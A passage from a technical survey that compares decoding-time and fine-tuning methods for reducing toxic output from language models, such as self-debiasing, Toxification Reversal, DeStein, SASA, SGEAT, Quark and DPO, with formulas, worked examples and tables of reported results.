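Their comparison of model sizes doesn't have this problem, because they ran every combination themselves on the same 1,000 prompts. Average maximum toxicity for GPT-2 XL was 0.508 without steering, 0.352 with a toxic model based on GPT-2 Small, and 0.278 with one based on GPT-2 XL itself. For Llama-2 70B, it was 0.371 without steering, 0.295 with a toxic model based on Llama-2 7B, and 0.277 with one based on Llama-2 70B itself. The smaller toxic models achieved most of the reduction in toxicity, but those that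 matched the steered model reduced it further.

DExperts showed no such penalty for small experts, probably because it subtracts one model from another of equal size, which cancels most of their shared weaknesses. DetoxiGen subtracts the toxic model from the base model, so if the toxic model is much smaller, the difference reflects its general weakness as well as its toxicity.

Niu and colleagues therefore recommend building the toxic counterpart from the base model itself. They keep its weights frozen and train only 100 artificial tokens, which make the model write abusive text when placed before the input. The tokens need very little storage, but each base model needs its own set, so one scorer can no longer serve many models. The approach is also similar to methods such as SASA, which steer a model using its own internal representations.

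## The case that a model can detoxify itself

DetoxiGen needs only 100 trained tokens to make a model write abuse, which suggests that the base model already contains most of what a toxic counterpart requires. Several groups of researchers go further and argue that the model can already tell abusive text from harmless text, so a second model is unnecessary.

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested whether models can tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. They gave nine models 10,000 sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups where any toxicity is mostly implicit, and asked them to answer 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, caught every toxic sentence and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The completion model it was built from also caught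 every toxic sentence but wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Completion models are bad at answering questions, so they could still represent the distinction internally.

A model that can recognise toxic text may still write it. When Zhang and colleagues had four of the instruction-trained models continue ToxiGen prompts, 34% to 40% of the continuations were toxic. Self-detoxification methods try to use the model's ability to recognise toxic text to control what it writes.

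### Self-debiasing

An early and very simple method comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. It encourages the model to be toxic and then suppresses whatever becomes more likely as a result. For each new token:

1. The model computes its usual next-token probabilities, p(v).
2. The software puts a description of the unwanted text in front of the prompt, such as "The following text contains a threat:", and the model computes the probabilities again. Call these p_tox(v).
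3. The software takes the difference Δ(v) = p(v) − p_tox(v). A negative value means that the description made the token more likely.
4. It lowers the probability of those tokens, leaves the others alone, and rescales so that the total is 1.

The rule for the last step is

p_new(v) ∝ α(Δ(v)) · p(v), where α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0.

The constant λ sets the steering strength. In the earlier example, the base model gives "jerk", "gentleman" and "character" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the description changes these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, only "jerk" becomes more likely, by 0.2. With λ = 10, its original probability is multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.14, and after rescaling the three tokens have 17%, 62% and 21%. With λ = 50, the probability of "jerk" is almost zero. The method can also use several descriptions at once, giving each token the largest penalty from any of them.

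The penalty depends on the difference between two probabilities, so it has little effect on rare words. If the description raises a slur's probability from 0.1% to 1%, Δ is only −0.009, and λ = 10 lowers the slur's probability by about 9%. DExperts uses ratios, so a tenfold gap between its two models would change the slur's probability much more. Self-debiasing therefore needs a large λ to remove rare slurs, but this also suppresses harmless words that the description makes slightly more likely.

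The method should also help less when the prompt is already abusive, since the description then adds little. Consistent with this, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* that self-debiasing with λ = 100 cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 38.2% to 20.3% on harmless prompts, but only from 84.2% to 65.5% on toxic ones. But DExperts was also less effective on the toxic prompts, so the description may not fully explain the difference.

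### Training a toxic model on the base model's own output

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on toxic text generated by GPT-2 Large. The larger model continued 5,000 of the most toxic RTP prompts under many sampling settings, producing about 130,000 texts. The fine-tuned model was toxic even when given harmless story prompts, with an average toxicity score of 0.592.

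This looks like DExperts' anti-expert without the human-labelled comments, but the steering rule is more drastic. The base model picks its k likeliest tokens, and the software then chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

exp(αu − v),

where u and v are a token's logits under the base model and the toxic model. Xu and colleagues set α to 0 in all their experiments, which discards the base model's preferences within the shortlist. If the toxic model gives "jerk", "gentleman" and "character" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the new probabilities are 6%, 47% and 47%. The base model thought "gentleman" three times as likely as "character", and that information is gone.

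With k = 10, average toxicity fell from 0.216 to 0.140 on story prompts and from 0.492 to 0.261 on toxic RTP prompts. With PPLM, it fell only to 0.187 and 0.460. These are averages over single continuations of up to 200 tokens, so they can't be compared with average maximum toxicity. The RTP result is less convincing than the story result because the toxic model was trained on continuations of the same 5,000 prompts used in the test.

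There is little evidence on the quality of the steered text. The researchers measured only the variety of words and word pairs, which rose from 54 to 83 on the story prompts. They count this as an improvement, but a method that ignored the base model's preferences would produce more varied text whether or not the text made sense. They decided against human ratings to avoid exposing people to abuse, and they did not report perplexity for the steered text.

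They also checked whether detoxification reduces mentions of minority groups, a side effect that most papers in this area ignore. On the toxic prompts, the share of texts mentioning a minority group fell from 0.151% to 0.082%, and to 0.048% with PPLM. In 5,000 texts, the first two figures would mean about eight mentions and four, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop is still expected, because a toxic model trained on abuse about minorities would steer the text away from the groups' names as well as from the insults.

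### Toxification Reversal

Leong and colleagues also prompted the model for toxicity, as Schick and colleagues had, but applied the correction inside the model. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 20 heads each. A prefix that makes the output toxic has to act through these heads, so it should be possible to measure its influence there and reverse it.

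For every new token, the model first reads the text with a negative prefix ("The following text is toxic, negative...") and with a positive one ("...polite, positive..."). For each head, the software records the output at the last token in both cases and subtracts:

Δv = v_negative − v_positive.

The model then reads the original text without a prefix, and the software changes each head's output v to

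v_new = v − (λ_norm)^0.4 · (λ_sim)^0.6 · Δv.

The factor λ_norm is 1 plus the length of Δv, so heads that respond strongly to the prefixes get a larger correction. The factor λ_sim is 1 plus the cosine similarity between v and the head's output at the end of the negative prefix, or 1 if that similarity is negative. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The software then rescales the corrected outputs in each layer to their original overall length, to keep them close to what the rest of the network normally receives.

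Leong and colleagues also examined where toxicity arises in the network. Switching off the correction in the lower layers had little effect, while switching it off in the upper-middle layers removed most of the benefit. For one prompt, in which a speaker threatens to react to a hand in the face, they estimated what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In the unmodified model, 14 violent verbs had a combined probability of over 20% at the final layer. With the correction, their combined probability was close to zero from about layer 16 onwards. This is fairly direct evidence that the toxic continuation forms inside the network before the logits are computed, though the detailed analysis covers only one prompt.

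On the usual measures, the method looked better than self-debiasing. All the figures below are for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.457 | 0.759 | 11.85 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 0.355 | 0.623 | 23.32 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.329 | 0.607 | 13.77 |
| DAPT | 0.331 | 0.558 | 22.47 |
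| DExperts | 0.292 | 0.492 | 13.59 |

DExperts scored lower on toxicity than Toxification Reversal at about the same perplexity, but Leong and colleagues argue that its score is misleading. They measured toxicity with a classifier they had trained on other RTP texts instead of Perspective, and when they read the outputs, they found that it missed toxicity more often in text from DExperts and GeDi. Three graduate students then compared 50 pairs of continuations. They judged Toxification Reversal less toxic than DExperts in 18.8% of judgments and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. This reverses the classifier's ranking, but the sample was small and the students agreed only modestly.

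Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can remove only the kinds of toxicity that its prefix brings out. If a model doesn't associate some form of abuse with the words "toxic" and "negative", the correction won't cover it. They suspect that this makes the method unsuitable for smaller models.

### DeStein

Toxification Reversal computes a new correction for every token, whereas in *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compute the correction once and reuse it for all prompts. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic, and used GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely without changing its meaning. They then discarded pairs in which the model gave one version a much higher probability than the other, since such pairs might differ in fluency as well as toxicity.

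For each attention head, the steering vector z is the average difference between the head's output on the polite texts and on the toxic ones. During generation the software changes the head's output h to

h_new = h + α_prob · α_contr · z.

Here α_contr is the overall steering strength, 0.38 for GPT-2 Large, and α_prob is the accuracy with which a linear classifier can separate toxic from polite texts using that head alone. The idea is to steer more where the model represents toxicity clearly. In practice the weighting is mild, because a head with chance accuracy still gets α_prob = 0.5. Replacing the individual weights with a single one raised average maximum toxicity only from 0.203 to 0.207.

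On an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts, DeStein lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203, compared with 0.270 for DExperts and 0.378 for DAPT. It raised perplexity from 27.3 to 37.8, which was still lower than with DExperts or DAPT. On Llama-2 7B, it lowered toxicity from 0.539 to 0.296 and raised perplexity from 17.7 to 29.2.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing their model-generated pairs with pairs from ParaDetox, a public collection of toxic sentences and polite rewrites by people. Average maximum toxicity was 0.327 with the ParaDetox pairs and 0.203 with the model's own. This supports the view that a model's own text is the best guide to its toxicity, but Perspective had selected the toxic half of the model's pairs and also graded the results, while ParaDetox has no such connection to the scorer. The test also used only 100 prompts.

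DeStein is a "self" method only in the sense that the toxic texts and the activations come from the base model, since Perspective chose the toxic texts and GPT-4 wrote the polite ones. Steering inside the network also lowered accuracy as well as fluency. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-2 13B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.0%, the same drop as after DAPT with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. DeStein reduced toxicity more, to 0.353 compared with 0.473 for DAPT.

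### SASA

*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA). SASA reads toxicity from the model's internal representations, as DeStein does, but changes the logits instead of the activations.

The preparation starts with a Jigsaw collection of about two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Ko and colleagues run each comment through the base model and save the embedding of the last token, which is the list of numbers the model would use to predict the next one. They assume that the embeddings of non-toxic and toxic comments each follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and that both distributions have the same shape. Three quantities then describe the two distributions: the average non-toxic embedding μ₁, the average toxic embedding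 μ₂, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction.

Under these assumptions, statistics supplies the best dividing line directly, without any training by trial and error. An embedding g counts as non-toxic if w·(g − b) is positive, where

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

The point b lies halfway between the two averages, and w sets how much each dimension counts. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the embeddings have two independent dimensions and the averages differ by 2 in both, but the variance is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Then w = (1, 0.25), so the first dimension counts four times as much.

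During generation, the software adds each candidate token to the text and computes the new embedding's margin, its signed distance from the dividing line:

m = w·(g − b)/‖w‖.

A large positive margin means that the text is far on the non-toxic side. A softmax over the candidates' margins turns them into numbers π_m that add up to 1, and the next token comes from

softmax(logit + β · π_m).

If "jerk", "gentleman" and "character" have margins of −2, 1 and 0.5, the softmax gives 0.03, 0.60 and 0.37. With β = 5, their original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 9%, 82% and 8%. As with RAD, only the differences between candidates matter, so the steering depends on the direction of the dividing line, w, not its position.

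Ko and colleagues illustrate SASA with a prompt in which a speaker says they hate someone, calls that person a drama queen, and begins a wish. The base model gave "die" a probability of 0.03 as the next word, among about 20 other candidates. "Die" had the most negative margin of the candidates, and SASA reduced its probability to 0.003.

They also prove that the rule is optimal for a particular goal. With p as the new distribution and p_ref as the base model's, it maximises

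Σ p(v)π_m(v) − (1/β) · KL(p‖p_ref).

The two terms have the same roles as in Mudgal and colleagues' objective. To find the maximum, one sets the derivative with respect to each p(v) to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

π_m(v) − (1/β) log[p(v)/p_ref(v)] = constant,

and therefore p(v) ∝ p_ref(v) · e^(βπ_m(v)), which is the softmax rule above.

The result is correct but less distinctive than it sounds. Ko and colleagues point out that RAD uses the same formula without a theoretical justification, but Mudgal and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula in 2023. Ko and colleagues' proof also takes the margins as given and considers one token at a time, so it doesn't show that the margin of an unfinished sentence predicts how the sentence will end. Mudgal and colleagues' value function was meant to solve that problem.

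The word "self" applies most loosely here, because SASA needs about as many human-labelled comments as RAD's reward model, even though it has no second network. Somebody also has to repeat the preparation for each new base model. SASA's definition of toxicity is broad as well. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly 0, which left 1,401,758 non-toxic comments and 597,754 toxic ones. Under DExperts' stricter rule, at least half of the raters had to find a comment toxic, which left only about 160,000 toxic comments. Most of SASA's "toxic" comments are therefore ones that only a minority of raters found toxic.

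The method does support the claim about representations, because a linear rule on the embeddings captures enough about toxicity to steer generation without further training of the network, even in models without any safety training.

### SASA against the prompt-based methods

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with self-debiasing and Toxification Reversal on GPT-2 Large, using the challenging subset and Perspective:

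| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.883 | 97.6% | 6.88 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.773 | 88.3% | 45.78 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.380 | 39.4% | 14.27 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 0.286 | 27.7% | 21.56 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 0.263 | 24.3% | 23.55 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.433 | 42.7% | 13.64 |
| SASA, β = 300 | 0.297 | 26.9% | 15.19 |
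| SASA, β = 500 | 0.267 | 23.6% | 15.40 |

They emphasise that at a perplexity of about 15, self-debiasing reached a toxicity of 0.380 and SASA 0.267. This comparison favours SASA, because its perplexity was 15.40 and self-debiasing's was 14.27. Linear interpolation between SASA's results at β = 100 and β = 300 gives a toxicity of about 0.378 at 14.27, so the two methods were nearly equal at that perplexity. SASA's advantage appears with stronger steering, since self-debiasing needed a perplexity of 23.55 to reduce toxicity to about 0.265, compared with SASA's 15.40 for 0.267.

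Toxification Reversal did badly here, while in Leong and colleagues' own experiment it came out ahead of self-debiasing. The prompts and the scorer were different. Leong and colleagues had also run self-debiasing with their own negative prefix, to keep the comparison fair, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The results for Toxification Reversal itself vary a great deal:

| Experiment | Base model | Change in average maximum toxicity | Change in perplexity |
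|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues, toxic prompts | GPT-2 Large | 0.759 to 0.607 | 11.9 to 13.8 |
| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | GPT-2 Large | 0.557 to 0.360 | 27.3 to 40.7 |
| Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | Llama-2 7B | 0.539 to 0.413 | 17.7 to 84.0 |
| Ko and colleagues, challenging subset | GPT-2 Large | 0.883 to 0.773 | 6.9 to 45.8 |

Both outside groups found a much larger loss of fluency than the method's inventors did. Both groups were promoting a competing method and had less reason to tune this one carefully. Still, the method is not a strong candidate for practical use if it works well only when its inventors run it.

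Ko and colleagues' main comparison is with RAD. On Llama-2-7b with the challenging subset, SASA's lowest average maximum toxicity was 0.426, against 0.481 for RAD, at similar perplexity. Most of the remaining toxicity was profanity. At that setting, the score for threats fell from 0.308 to 0.024 and the score for identity attacks from 0.249 to 0.017, but profanity fell only from 0.929 to 0.380. One failure began with a prompt about automated voices that "don't give a", where nearly every natural next word is a swear word. Adding a filter with 403 banned words lowered average maximum toxicity to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

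### Self-reflective detoxification

Zhang and colleagues' own method goes furthest in relying on the model, and uses neither a separate scorer nor new human labels. It has three stages:

1. **Signal list.** The model continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts, reads its own continuations and marks the expressions it considers toxic. The 50 or so most frequent ones become a list of warning signs.
2. **Training pairs.** The model writes new continuations. Whenever a word from the list appears, the same model judges whether the sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and carries on from the new version. The software saves the original and the rewrite as a pair.
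3. **Fine-tuning.** DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

The list means the model doesn't have to evaluate every sentence, and whether a listed word is a problem depends on its context. The last stage changes the weights, so this is as much a fine-tuning method as a self-detoxification method, and the finished model generates text in the usual way.

The researchers made pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested on 4,000 others. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on ParaDetox and on the training data from DetoxLLM, which ChatGPT had helped to write. The table gives the percentage of all continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, which is a different measure from the toxic rate over 25 attempts:

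| Model | Unmodified | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

A model's own pairs gave the best result every time. Part of the advantage probably comes from the prompts, since only these pairs came from the same collection as the test. A comparison with *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem because both methods built their training data from the same 6,000 prompts. *CMD* also describes its method as self-detoxification, but it uses a separate network to find toxic passages and Perspective to score them. It first cleans up the context and then trains the model to continue from the clean version. The share of toxic continuations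 from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD and to 11.4% with self-reflection. The 3-point gap between the two methods is much smaller than the one in the table.

The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the models' general abilities. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.5% on MMLU before and 47.6% after, and Qwen2.5's score rose from 60.5% to 63.2%. Llama-3.1's perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44, but a value as low as 1.85 usually means repetitive text, so the increase may not mean the text got worse.

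The rewrites were almost never toxic, with at most 0.02% scoring above 0.5, while the fine-tuned models still produced toxic text 8% to 21.5% of the time. The models were evidently much better at repairing sentences they had flagged than at learning from those repairs to avoid such sentences. However, the 0.02% covers only sentences that the model caught and excludes those that contained no word from the list.

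This method also depends on human judgment. Zhang and colleagues chose instruction-trained models because they recognised toxicity best, and they attribute that ability partly to alignment training, in which developers teach a model what people consider acceptable. The method relies on what the model learned in that training, so it may be much less effective with a plain completion model like the one that flagged half of the harmless sentences.

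## The case for changing the model's weights

People who favour changing the weights do so mainly because training happens once and replies then take no more computation than before, an advantage that self-reflective detoxification shares. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about a model with 530 billion weights. Generating text with it takes 16 high-end GPUs, while running calculations backwards through it, as PPLM does for every token, takes 280. Fine-tuning also needs backward calculations, but only during training.

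A second argument is that training shifts the whole distribution of texts. A steering method corrects one token at a time, and its scorer must predict how an unfinished sentence will end. Training can score the finished text and make the model less likely to begin sentences that turn toxic. Anyone who downloads the fine-tuned model also gets the less toxic version, whereas steering only works for people who run it.

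### Training on clean text

DAPT, the oldest fine-tuning baseline, continues the model's original training on clean documents. It minimises

−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the t-th token of a document. Each step raises the probability of the tokens that occur in the document, and the probabilities of other tokens fall because the total must stay at 1. Nothing in this objective refers to toxicity. An insult becomes less likely mainly in the kinds of context that clean documents contain, and the least toxic 2% of a web corpus rarely contains the first half of an abusive sentence.

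Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to training on filtered data in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with it. DAPT lowered the toxic rate of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 51% to 33% on harmless prompts, but only from 90% to 79% on toxic ones.

Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the web documents with text the model generates itself, a method they call SGEAT. The model generates 100,000 documents, Perspective scores them, and the less toxic half becomes the training data. In the best version, the researchers first prompt the model with the opening halves of its least toxic documents to generate more. They suggest that this text works well because it covers what the model is likely to generate.

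They tested it on all of RTP, with toxic and harmless prompts together, and ran decoding-time methods on the same model:

| Method, 1.3B model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity on held-out text | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 59% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Training on harmless Jigsaw comments | 0.58 | 61% | 11.51 | 54.6% |
| DAPT | 0.47 | 43% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
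| SGEAT | 0.43 | 37% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| Resampling, up to 4 drafts | 0.45 | 39% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 18% | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| SGEAT and resampling | 0.33 | 21% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| SGEAT and DExperts | 0.27 | 14% | 20.21 | 44.9% |

DExperts removed far more toxicity than any of the training methods, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks by 8.1 percentage points, to slightly below that of an unmodified model a tenth of the size. SGEAT left accuracy unchanged. An operator could limit this loss by switching DExperts off for quiz questions, but a general-purpose assistant may get a quiz question and a prompt that provokes toxic output in the same conversation.

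Resampling worked surprisingly poorly. A toxic text should get through only if four drafts in a row are toxic. If one in five drafts for a prompt is toxic, the chance of a toxic text among 25 accepted ones is about 4%. Yet 28% of the harmless prompts produced at least one. Either many of these prompts lead to toxic text in nearly half of all drafts, or the filter accepted texts that the grading counted as toxic. Even so, resampling combined with SGEAT had about the same toxic rate as DExperts without the loss of accuracy, which is arguably the best result in the table.

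Larger models were no more toxic than small ones at the start, but they were harder to change:

| Model size | Toxic rate, unmodified | Toxic rate, DAPT | Toxic rate, SGEAT | Change in accuracy with SGEAT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% | 37% | 30% | −0.4 |
| 357M | 58% | 43% | 36% | −0.7 |
| 1.3B | 59% | 43% | 37% | +0.1 |
| 8.3B | 59% | 45% | 38% | −0.9 |
| 530B | 59% | 49% | 43% | −2.0 |

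Training the largest model for five passes over the data instead of three lowered its toxic rate to 39%, but also lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Training only small added layers, called adapters, and leaving the original weights frozen worked better, with a toxic rate of 41% and a 1.3-point drop in accuracy. Even so, at 530 billion weights, about two prompts in five still led to something toxic within 25 tries, which is a problem for the view that training is a one-off expense that takes care of toxicity.

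### Training on a score

DAPT and SGEAT train only on text that passed a filter. With reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own bad output. The model generates a continuation, a scorer gives that continuation a reward, and training makes high-scoring continuations more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

PPO is the best-known version. It limits how far the model can move in a single update, and it usually trains a second network to predict the reward, so that a text counts as good only if it beats expectations. As in PPLM, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model discourages odd text that happens to score well. For a prompt x and a continuation y, training tries to maximise

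average r(x, y) − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where r is the reward, p the model in training and p₀ the original. Here a larger β means a smaller change. The best possible solution is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose 3% of a model's continuations are toxic, and the reward is 0 for those and 1 for the rest. With β = 0.5, every non-toxic continuation gets a weight of e², or about 7.4, and the toxic share falls to 0.4%. With β = 0.2, it falls to 0.02%.

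This is the formula Mudgal and colleagues derived for decoding, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. Steering and training therefore have much the same target, and the claim that training "shifts the whole distribution" separates them less in principle than it seems to. In practice, steering may fail because the scorer misjudges unfinished text, while training may fail because the optimiser stops short of the solution or exploits the scorer's errors.

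### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, looked for a simpler way to train on a score, without PPO's second network and its sensitive settings. They start by having the model continue every training prompt and scoring the results. The method then repeats three steps:

1. **Sorting.** The software ranks all the texts collected so far by reward and divides them into K equal groups, or quantiles. Each group has its own reward token, from r₁ for the worst to r_K for the best.
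2. **Training.** The model learns to predict each text with its group's reward token in front of the prompt.
3. **Sampling.** The model continues the training prompts again, this time with r_K in front, and the new texts join the pool.

The training step maximises

log p(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL(p₀‖p),

averaged over the groups and the texts in them. The first term is ordinary language-model training on labelled examples. The second adds up, token by token, how far the model has moved from the original. After training, the software always puts r_K in front of the prompt.

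Quark resembles the attribute conditioning that Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020, where a "non-toxic" marker barely helped. The main difference is that Quark keeps generating and sorting new text, so the texts it ranks best become less toxic as training continues. Without the reward tokens, training on the best texts left a toxic rate of 14.6% on validation prompts, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

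Training on the bad examples also helps keep the output varied. When training kept the tokens but used only the best group, the toxic rate fell to 1.4%, but Dist-2 dropped from 0.79 to 0.43 as the model became repetitive. Removing the KL penalty had a much smaller effect, changing the toxic rate from 3.5% to 3.1% and perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

In the main experiment, Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 RTP prompts with five quantiles. Perspective provided the reward and also scored the results. They tested on the same 10,000 harmless prompts as Liu and colleagues, and on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas not used in training. They ran PPO themselves and took the other RTP baselines from the DExperts paper.

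| Method | Average maximum toxicity, RTP | Toxic rate, RTP | Average maximum toxicity, WritingPrompts | Toxic rate, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 0.572 | 61.0% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 0.442 | 36.3% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 0.261 | 5.0% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 0.343 | 15.6% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.234 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.193 | 1.8% |

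Training on a score worked much better here than training on clean text, and better than steering. The WritingPrompts result is the more impressive one because it shows that Quark's gains extend beyond RTP-style openings. The comparison between PPO and Quark is sound because one team ran both at about the same time. The gap between Quark and DExperts is less certain because the DExperts RTP score is a year older and later papers reuse Quark's numbers.

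Quark also scores better than DExperts on fluency, with a perplexity of 12.47 on RTP against 32.41, but most of the gap seems to come from an error in the comparison. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25.45 for unmodified GPT-2 Large on these prompts. The Quark table gives 11.31 for the same model but keeps the 2021 figures for DExperts and DAPT, so it apparently mixes two ways of measuring perplexity. Relative to the unmodified model in each experiment, Quark still does better, but by much less, raising perplexity by 10% compared with 26% for PPO and 27% for DExperts.

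Human raters saw smaller differences too. Lu, Welleck and colleagues took 100 prompts from each set and had three people judge each pair of continuations, with ties allowed. On RTP, raters found Quark less toxic than unmodified GPT-2 in 21% of judgments and more toxic in 7%. The split was 14% to 10% against DExperts and 12% to 12% against both DAPT and PPO, although the paper's text describes Quark as less toxic than every baseline. On WritingPrompts, raters judged Quark less toxic more often than more toxic in every comparison, including by 16% to 7% against DExperts and 15% to 8% against PPO.

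Raters again saw single continuations, which probably explains the tie between Quark and DAPT, as it does the modest margins in the DExperts study. By the same calculation as for that study, about 1.8% of DAPT's continuations and 0.1% of Quark's would be toxic, and a hundred prompts are too few to detect such a difference reliably.

### Training on pairs

DPO needs no scorer during training. For detoxification, each of its training pairs has a harmless continuation y⁺ and a toxic continuation y⁻ of the same prompt. Training minimises

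−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a text has become since training began, and the loss falls as the gap between the two grows.

The loss depends only on the gap, which can have side effects. Suppose the harmless text starts with a probability of 0.30 and the toxic one with 0.60. Moving them to 0.45 and 0.40 gives a gap of 0.81. Moving them to 0.20 and 0.18 gives almost the same gap and loss, but the harmless text becomes less likely than before, and 62% of the probability is now on texts that nobody compared.

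Meng and colleagues decided against DPO for another reason. A toxicity scorer gives each text a number, but a preference pair records only which text scored lower, so they argue that using the number directly is much more effective. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare DPO with steering, and Mudgal and colleagues did, but not on a toxicity benchmark, so this evidence doesn't show how the two compare on toxicity.

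### Both families on one model

The experiment by Meng and colleagues is especially useful because they ran a decoding-time method and two training methods on the same model, Llama-7B. The decoding-time method, NADO, trains a smaller network to estimate R, the probability that a text will turn out harmless if the base model finishes it. It then samples from

q(v) ∝ p(v) · R(text with v added).

The researchers' own method uses the same distribution q as a training target. While the model trains on ordinary text, a penalty on KL(p‖q) pulls its probabilities towards those of q. The smaller network then learns new estimates from the updated model, and the process repeats for five rounds. The third method is plain reinforcement learning with the toxicity scores as the reward.

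The experiments used RTP and ToxiGen, with 50,000 prompts from each for fine-tuning and 5,000 for testing. The model generated 32 tokens per prompt. The RTP results are average Perspective scores, not the average maximum toxicity used elsewhere. The ToxiGen results are the share of texts marked as toxic by a classifier released with the dataset.

| Method, Llama-7B | Average toxicity, RTP | Toxic share, ToxiGen |
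|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| NADO, decoding only | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuning towards the steered distribution | 0.259 | 11.0% |

Both training methods beat steering on both datasets. None of the baseline results were carried over from earlier work, and every row used the same scorer. The first and last methods are especially comparable in one respect, since both use the same kind of network to estimate R. Comparing them suggests that repeatedly training on a steered distribution can work better than steering once.

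This comparison doesn't show that training beats steering in general. NADO is only one decoding-time method, and it lowered toxicity on RTP by just 8%. Deng and Raffel's RAD, even with a badly matched scorer, cut average maximum toxicity on LLaMA 7B by 35% at β = 100. The two measures differ, but NADO still looks like a weak example of decoding-time methods. The table also has only one setting per method. Stronger steering might have closed the gap but made the text less fluent, and the table doesn't include fluency.

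It is also unclear whether some methods were trained on the test prompts. According to the paper, the researchers sampled 32 texts for each prompt "in the evaluation set" for reinforcement learning, and they describe NADO's data in much the same way. Taken literally, this means that both methods were trained on the test prompts while the fine-tuning method wasn't. That would make the fine-tuning method's lead more impressive, but the wording may just be loose.

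A second experiment tested whether the methods damaged other abilities. The training data was now half ToxiGen and half Wikipedia text, and the researchers added another model, Falcon-7B. They also tried a second penalty to keep each model close to its original version on the Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxic share, Llama-7B | Commonsense accuracy, Llama-7B | Toxic share, Falcon-7B | Commonsense accuracy, Falcon-7B |
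|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.0% | 75.6% | 14.0% | 76.1% |
| Training on filtered text | 21.9% | 75.1% | 13.6% | 74.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 73.2% | 9.8% | 74.4% |
| NADO, decoding only | 16.8% | 71.4% | 7.3% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuning, toxicity penalty only | 13.6% | 71.9% | 7.1% | 71.8% |
| Fine-tuning, both penalties | 14.2% | 73.6% | 7.3% | 74.5% |

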